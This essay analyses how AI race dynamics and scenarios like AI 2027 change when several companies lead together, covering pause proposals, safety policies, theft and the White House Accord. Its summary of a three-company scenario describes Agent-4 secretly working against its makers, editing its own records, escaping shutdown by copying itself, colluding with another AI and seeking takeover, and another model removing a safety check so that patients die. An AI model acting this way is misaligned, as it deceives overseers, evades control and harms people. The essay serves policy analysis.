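Real companies fall somewhere between these two cases. Public benchmarks show them roughly how good their rivals' released models are, but not how good the internal models are. The margins of error are also larger than most of the leads in 2026, so a company may not know whether it is first.

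### Where the model fits badly

The direction of the model's result is more useful than the exact percentages, which are not forecasts. Every figure looks high because, in the model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

In the model, the race has a single finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins everything. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 was like that. OpenAI lost first place to Google for three weeks and won it back, and Google recovered from being more than six months behind. Companies that lost the lead for a month lost some customers and pride. The model is a better guide to a period when companies think the next AI model will decide the race, as the people at the fictional OpenBrain do in 2027. Companies that expect that period soon may start to act as though it has arrived.

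Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that caution only slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues instead that a company's reputation for safety attracts staff and pushes other companies to copy its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If he is right, some precautions partly make up for the delay they cause. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a practice that attracts recruits may delay a company far less than a two-month pause would.

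Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

Another assumption is that every team understands the risk it is running, but real companies disagree about how big it is. A company that thinks its AI is safe will keep going, so a more worried company with a small lead over it can slow down only a little before falling behind.

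### The case that near-equals can agree

Each team in the model chooses its precautions separately. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that teams could reduce the danger by agreeing on common aims, merging, or making a deal about safety. Such deals might be easier to reach in a close race, because no team would have to give up a large lead.

Whether a close race makes it harder to slow down depends on the kind of deal. If every company pauses for two months, the gaps between them stay the same. But if the deal limits capability, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up, so it loses its whole lead, whether that is six months or two weeks. A capability limit should therefore be much easier to accept when the companies are nearly level.

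The same applies to *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to pause together when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model. In a close race, the others would probably be about to find the same capabilities in their own models.

A deal also lets the companies slow down for longer. In November 2026 Anthropic was only about a month ahead of OpenAI, but over the summer the best American model had been an average of 5.9 months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the American companies slowed down together, they could delay by up to six months without falling behind China. They would be in roughly OpenBrain's position, except that several companies would have to agree on how to use the time.

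But a close race also makes cheating more tempting. A company that secretly works through a two-month pause gains two months on its rivals. That is enough to move from second place to first if the gap is two weeks, but if the gap is six months, the company is still four months behind.

In a simple model, whether a company gains by cheating on a deal to slow down depends on how quickly it is caught. Suppose each of two companies values a month of joint restraint at 3, a month of open racing at 1, and a month of secretly racing while the other holds back at 5. There are *N* months left, and once a cheat is caught, both companies race for the remaining months. Cheating for *k* months before being caught is then worth 5*k* + (*N* − *k*), compared with 3*N* for keeping the deal, so cheating is worth more only if *k* is more than half of *N*. Inspectors therefore have six months to catch a cheat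 if a year is left, but only one month if two months are left.

The payoffs are invented, but the pattern explains why proposals for slowing down rely so heavily on outside inspectors. It also conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing more about rivals often increases the danger. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Inspectors would avoid some of the conflict if they confirmed that a company is keeping a deal without telling its rivals how good its models are.

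### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading companies had already made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

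Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, and the new version in February 2026 went further by making the company's promise to delay a dangerous model depend on having a significant lead over competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that if a less careful company is about to release an equally dangerous model, stopping may do little to reduce the total risk and would leave that company in the lead.

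These clauses have little effect on a company in OpenBrain's position, because no rival has a comparable system. When several companies are close together, a single careless release could loosen the rules at every company with such a clause. Anthropic's condition is also hard to meet in a close race. In September 2026, one well-known index ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and another ranked it behind. If two companies each believe they have no significant lead, a promise like this binds neither, even if both think the danger is serious.

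### Calls for a slower pace

The calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the leading companies. In late July, more than 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not commit any company to slowing down.

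Amodei (2026) followed on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for thinking progress had become too fast. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the internet.

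Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei warned that some useful forms of the second step would raise legal difficulties and need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

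He thought that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead. They can do this only if they slow down together. He also accepted that they could not slow down by more than the American lead, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead.

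*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after it appeared. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work.

This is good evidence that near-equals can agree in principle. It is hard to imagine OpenBrain's chief executive making the same offer to competitors six months behind. But the endorsements commit no one to much, since none sets a speed or a date. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described disagreements over a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules. That principle is reasonable, but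 it also leaves OpenAI free to keep its pace until governments set those rules.

### Rules that apply to every company

In August, the AI Futures Project had published a more detailed plan, *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out four ways for the US government to slow all the leading American companies at once.

The simplest option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

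The second option would require each company to use at least, say, 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its AI more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly everything from the safety share. Competition would discourage them from disguising other research as safety work, because a company that did so would use its own computing power and then have to share the results with its rivals.

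A third option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. In December 2026, they could use only models from about March or earlier. The project considers this a substitute for the second option, and thinks it would have the largest effect if AI were otherwise about to speed up research dramatically.

The last option is a limit on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe. In the project's illustration, full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China, which works out at roughly 1% per company per month with three leading companies. At that rate, three companies would have a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months, if their risks were independent, and one company would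 have a risk of about 17%.

Several companies with equally powerful AI create several chances for something to go wrong, even if none of them skimps on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this risk because, in the paper's model, only the winning team can cause a disaster.

All four options treat the companies alike, so the leader could slow down without losing first place to the company behind it. China could still continue. The project estimates that the American lead is 4–8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. By November, Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they now expected AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

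### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought the companies should slow down without waiting for anyone. Berkowitz quotes the challenge Sacks posted on the night of Amodei's September essay: "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for smaller competitors.

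Sacks argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the frontier and could agree not to build superintelligence. He said they had selfish reasons to be careful, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that the fears were overblown and said they were "becoming a panic".

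He has a point about responsibility. Nobody was forcing the companies to train their next models, and a company that expects a catastrophe has a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. But two companies could not have stopped frontier progress by themselves for long. Google was one to two months behind the leader in November, so if the two had agreed to pause without Google, it would have passed them in about that time.

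His test also doesn't distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one. A company would call for regulation and keep developing AI at the same pace if it wanted rules only to hurt its competitors, or if it wanted everyone to slow down but expected to lose first place if it slowed down alone. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that teams will behave like the sincere company even if they would all prefer a safer race. A step that a company takes alone, and that puts it at a disadvantage, is better evidence of its motives than anything it asks of others.

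### What the companies actually delayed

In the eleven weeks after the September call, the companies showed little sign of slowing down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a better model than any they had on sale when the call was made. Some of these models were probably close to finished by September, so their release doesn't prove that the companies were insincere. OpenAI did postpone its plans to sell shares to the public, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do. The postponement relieved some commercial pressure but did not delay a model.

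The first delays came on 30 November, with Amodei's second essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself.

| Step | How long | What Anthropic can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training of its next model | From November to January, or longer | Work on security and alignment |
| Keep each new frontier model out of research on making AI more capable | 14 days after training | Use the model for safety and security |
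| Stop general release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Use the models internally |

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior, to safety and security work. That may slow its progress as well, though nobody has estimated by how much. Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused the delay. Amodei could extend the delay if he is unhappy with the company's progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

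If the full six-week delay carried through to Anthropic's next major model and nobody else slowed down, Anthropic would go from a month ahead of OpenAI to about two weeks behind. According to Parekh, Amodei acknowledged this disadvantage, noting that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose less ground than that, because it can keep improving its existing models and preparing for the delayed training run.

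The 14-day wait causes a much smaller delay. Suppose Anthropic's older models make its progress 1.7 times as fast as normal, and a new one would make it twice as fast. Using the older models for 14 days would lose 4.2 days of normal progress, or about two days at the new pace. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set Anthropic back 9 to 14 days on the same assumptions. But if a new model doubled the pace, from twice the normal rate to four times, the 14-day wait would set it back a week and a 90-day wait would set it back a month and a half. The limit therefore causes the most delay when AI is speeding up research the most, and a company with a one-month lead would be reluctant to adopt the longer wait alone.

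The pause on releases is harder to count as slowing down. Anthropic gives up sales and its place in the public rankings, and people outside the company are safer from misuse. But Anthropic can use a new model in its own research after two weeks, while its customers and competitors wait much longer. The gap between its internal and public models would grow, as OpenBrain's does in AI 2027.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The company had first sold shares to the public only on 19 November. Investors may have thought that six weeks would do little harm, or liked the prospect of laws that would also hold back Anthropic's rivals. The rise suggests that a company can survive a short delay commercially, which weakens one common excuse for not trying, but it provides less evidence about a long delay.

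Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the safety community once close to Anthropic was increasingly critical of it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is harder to make against Anthropic after the training delay, because the company had done a little of what he dared it to do in September.

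Anthropic's delay is evidence that even a company with a small lead will sometimes slow down. The delay was six weeks, much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. The other companies' response will show whether a short delay by one company makes it easier for the rest to slow down too, as his Race to the Top predicts, or just gives them a chance to get ahead.

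## How the scenario changes when several companies reach the front together

The vote on Agent-4 is one of several turning points in AI 2027. China's theft of Agent-2, the US government's growing control over OpenBrain, and the deals between the American and Chinese AIs also shape the ending. All of these happen while one American company has the best AI.

### Theft

In AI 2027, China's intelligence agencies have to choose when to steal a model from OpenBrain. They expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 in 2026 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50% but might leave them unable to steal later models, so they wait and steal Agent-2 instead.

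That dilemma mostly goes away when several companies are at the front, because a thief who has robbed one company can try another. The second-best company is also worth robbing. In the scenario, stealing from OpenBrain's American rivals would gain China little, because they are at most three months ahead of DeepCent in mid-2026. Judging by the real gaps in public scores, stealing the best model from any of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in November 2026 would probably have gained China about four months or more.

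When several companies have frontier AI, the risk of theft depends most on the one with the weakest security. Suppose a thief makes independent attempts on three companies, with a 20% chance of success at each of two careful ones and a 60% chance at a careless one. The chance that at least one attempt works is 74%. Halving the risk at one careful company lowers this to 71%, while halving it at the careless company lowers it to 55%. In AI 2027, only OpenBrain has the best AI, so halving its own risk of theft halves the risk that the best AI is stolen.

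A close race also gives companies a reason to spend too little on security. When a company moves staff from research to security, only that company loses the research time, but its American rivals also benefit if China steals nothing from it. The government could require the same protection everywhere. In the scenario, the government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team after the theft and later extends some measures to the trailing companies. With three or four leaders, it would have to guard all of them that closely from the start.

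Methods are harder to guard than models, because an employee can explain many of them in a conversation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and a spy keeps passing methods to Beijing until the US government wiretaps employees in August 2027. If several companies were in the lead, an intelligence service with spies at each could combine their best methods, which none of the companies could do alone.

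With several companies at the front, spies would find it harder to choose which one to infiltrate. In AI 2027, Chinese agents have spent years infiltrating OpenBrain, and Russia fails to steal Agent-2 partly because it infiltrated the wrong places. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each led at least one major index, so nobody could have known years earlier where the best model would be. China could probably infiltrate all three, but a smaller country might lack the resources.

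### A government with several companies to deal with

The government in AI 2027 deals mainly with OpenBrain. In February 2027, tech industry advisers persuade the President not to nationalize the company. By August, the White House has a plan to give OpenBrain the trailing companies' datacenters if China threatens America's lead. In October, it considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

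In AI 2027, the plan for the datacenters is simple because nobody doubts which company should get them. A president relying on public scores in early September 2026 would have chosen OpenAI by one index and Anthropic by another. In early November, the choice might have been Google. Each choice would have meant closing companies whose AI was about as good as the winner's and losing whatever they had in development.

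However, the government can be tougher with any one company when the field is close, because it has substitutes. On 27 February 2026 the newsletter ExoBrain (2026) reported that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until the end of the day to allow unrestricted military use of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act, the law the President uses in AI 2027 to move chips to OpenBrain. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that the military can do without Anthropic and compulsion implies that it needs the company.

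That spring the White House also asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, officials worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, examine their new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

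The government's strongest intervention came in June, when it effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). This is why customers lost Fable 5 so soon after its launch, and it stayed off the market for most of the month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that his company had to work "very closely" with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6.

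In AI 2027, the trailing companies unsuccessfully ask the government to restrain the leader, whereas the real government acted within days to stop the leader from selling its best model, Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only about three weeks behind on the ECI, so American customers could still buy something almost as good. There is no evidence that this influenced officials, but the same order would have hurt the country much more if the next best model had been six months behind. Taking a model off the market also doesn't by itself stop the company from using it for research, which is the source of OpenBrain's advantage.

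### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

The Accord calls for each company to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

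| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Outside auditor | Assess the controls independently |
| Committee of independent directors | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them |

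The Accord creates no legal duties, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

In October the government's new Super Intelligence Force began work and told the companies to report rogue behavior by their AIs (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Deadlines followed in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a first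 meeting of the board committee, but no deadline requires the auditors to finish any work.

The Accord's board committees are very different from OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, on which government officials sit and vote. Each committee oversees only its own company, and no official or rival has a seat. If one company's safety team found signs that its model was misaligned, as Agent-4 is in AI 2027, its directors could shelve the model, but the other five companies could carry on with theirs. The Accord also leaves each company's chips where they are. It treats the companies alike, which suits a close race, but it gives nobody the power to slow them all down.

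### A scenario with three American leaders

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which Steven Veld wrote with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. The scenario keeps AI 2027's dates but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start 2027 only a month behind.

He also lets Agent-4 resist shutdown. His smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent, and the AIs' persuasiveness more important.

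In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, as in AI 2027, and DeepCent turns it into Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph adopt "neuralese", a way for AIs to reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Elaris holds off because neuralese makes cheating harder to catch. The companies need revenue, so they release powerful models early. NeuroMorph's model updates the software that dispenses drugs at a hospital network. It removes a safety check to make the software faster, even though it has identified the risk of overdoses, and four patients die.

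The deaths anger the public and lead to new government oversight. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to build Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese but stays honest. OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for safety and pulls further ahead.

Agent-4 appears at OpenBrain in September and secretly works against its makers. It expects them to find out, so it uses its control of the company's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy. Deep-1 is misaligned too, and the two AIs join forces inside DeepCent. After the memo about Agent-4 reaches the press in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has edited its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3. Officials judge that Agent-4 is more likely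 than not misaligned and shut it down. DeepCent freezes its copies as well, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to computers around the world.

By November the US is behind China, whose AI has learned a great deal from Agent-4. The President sells most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Agent-4 publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them the US means to dominate them. The US offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil, and begin using Agent-4. Agent-4 gains control of weapons in many of these countries and helps terrorists make dangerous viruses, though it and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world.

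In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if American AI development continues. The misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, with 50% going to China's AI, now called Deep-2, and 25% to Agent-4. Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25% for the US and its allies. The White House accepts. The public sees only an arms-control treaty, which at first requires shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. A new AI, Consensus-1, enforces both the treaty and the secret deal, and humanity survives and prospers.

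### What the three-company scenario can tell us

Veld changed both OpenBrain's lead and Agent-4's behavior, so his story doesn't isolate the effect of a close race. An Agent-4 that resists shutdown could escape and recruit governments even if OpenBrain had no American rivals. In a comment published with the story, Kokotajlo admits that having Agent-4 simply give up was a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

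OpenBrain also widens its one-month lead during the summer, and in September it alone has Agent-4. AI 2027 therefore describes a close race that one company starts to win, and leaves open what happens if two companies build something like Agent-4 in the same month.

The rivals make one clear difference, which is that the government can use Elara-3 when it shuts Agent-4 down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has to start again from a weaker model. But Elara-3 is available only because Elaris solved alignment, and Veld says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

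He expects more companies to produce a wider variety of AIs, some aligned and some not. We can illustrate this with three hypothetical companies that each have the same, independent chance of building an aligned AI.

| Chance for each company | All three aligned | Some aligned, some not | None aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51% | 48% | 1% |

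If each company has an independent 50% chance of aligning its AI, three companies have a 1 in 8 chance of all failing and a 1 in 8 chance of all succeeding. Usually, some succeed and others fail, so three companies are safer than one only if an aligned AI can hold off a misaligned one of similar ability. The chance that all three fail is probably higher than 1 in 8, because the companies use similar training methods and could all make the same mistake.

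Veld sees advantages for both aligned and misaligned AIs. The truth supports an aligned AI's case, and people can help it, including by giving it chips. A misaligned AI can break laws and needs nobody's permission, and in some areas, such as biological weapons, attacking may be easier than defending. Elara-3 comes out ahead in his story largely because it has America's computing power, so an aligned AI at a company with less of it might do much worse.

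He also thinks that competition for revenue will push companies to release powerful AIs to the public sooner, which would alert people to the danger. Real companies have done this for most of 2025 and 2026, but Anthropic's decision in November to suspend general releases of new frontier models shows that a close race doesn't guarantee early public release.

Kokotajlo found the sequence of crisis and treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, though similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises. He thought the US might instead have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. Veld himself considers it just as plausible that the deal collapses, and says he wrote the version where it holds partly because it was easier to work out.

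### Who ends up with the power

In AI 2027, the White House worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, whatever goals its AI might have. The AI Futures Project took this concern further in October 2025 with a scenario by Alex Kastner in which the head of an AI company quietly takes over the world.

Such a takeover is harder if other companies have equally good AI. Rivals could examine a model they suspected with tools as capable as the model, as Elara-3 does in Veld's story, and a government that distrusted one company could buy from another. Employees of rival companies can also act together, as they did in the July letter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) afterward that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but didn't want one yet.

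How long this protection lasts depends on the speed of research. In 2026, a one-month lead was too small for most customers to notice. At Agent-4's speed, the same lead could equal years of normal research. Companies only a month apart could then differ too much in ability to check one another.

The companies could also share power instead of competing for it. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is sensible, but regular meetings also make it easier for the six companies to agree on other things. AIs can collude too, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo in September 2025, says that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything. If she is right, going from one such system to five barely spreads power unless many more people have a say in what the five do.

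### Does it matter who gets there first?

The writer SE Gyges criticized AI 2027 more harshly for its missing competitors. In Gyges's reading, OpenBrain is plainly OpenAI, and the story removes every other company that might matter. Gyges also objected that Chinese AI is always misaligned in the story while American AI has a chance of being safe, which makes safety and an American victory the same goal. Gyges thought the story flattered OpenAI's business plan too, because the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and gives OpenBrain their chips.

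A reader who defended the scenario replied that who builds the first superintelligence matters much less than whether it is aligned. The reader argued that even without American competitors, DeepCent would probably automate its research and build a misaligned AI. The reader added that the rivals are still in the story, with weaker models and slower research, and that the story would work equally well if OpenBrain were another company. Gyges answered that a story with that message should not have made an arms race with China its main plot.

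Gyges is right that the rivals in AI 2027 have almost no influence on events, and the real field has been much closer. The suspicion that the scenario advertises OpenAI's business plan is weaker, because Kokotajlo left the company over safety and, in the race ending, everyone dies because OpenBrain rushes.

The reply is right that a misaligned superintelligence would be equally deadly whichever company built it. But who builds the AI still affects how much care goes into it and who controls it if alignment works. The reply also assumes that one superintelligence will come first and that its aims will determine the outcome. If two companies build superintelligence within weeks of each other, the outcome may depend on how their AIs deal with one another.

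### Which parts need a single leader

AI 2027's events depend on OpenBrain's lead to very different degrees.

| Part of the plot | With several leaders |
|---|---|
| China steals a leading model | More likely, because there are more targets |
| A misaligned AI designs its own successor | Could happen at any of the companies |
| American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal | Still possible, with more parties to it |
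| Only a few hundred people know what the best AI can do | Less likely, because rivals have similar models to sell |
| The President concentrates chips in one company | Possible, but he has to choose between near-equals |
| The trailing companies fail to restrain the leader | Needs a leader that the government can't do without |
| One committee's vote decides what happens | Needs a single leader |

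Most of AI 2027's account of misaligned AI still applies when several companies reach the front together, because it requires only one company to make a serious mistake. But its account of a few people deciding for everyone depends on OpenBrain's lead.

A government could recreate that lead by merging the companies. In Veld's story, the year begins with three companies, which become one within about two months of Agent-4's arrival. A new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders takes charge. The US gives its closest allies limited votes on the most important decisions, which is more than they get in AI 2027. Otherwise, a small group at one company again makes the decisions.
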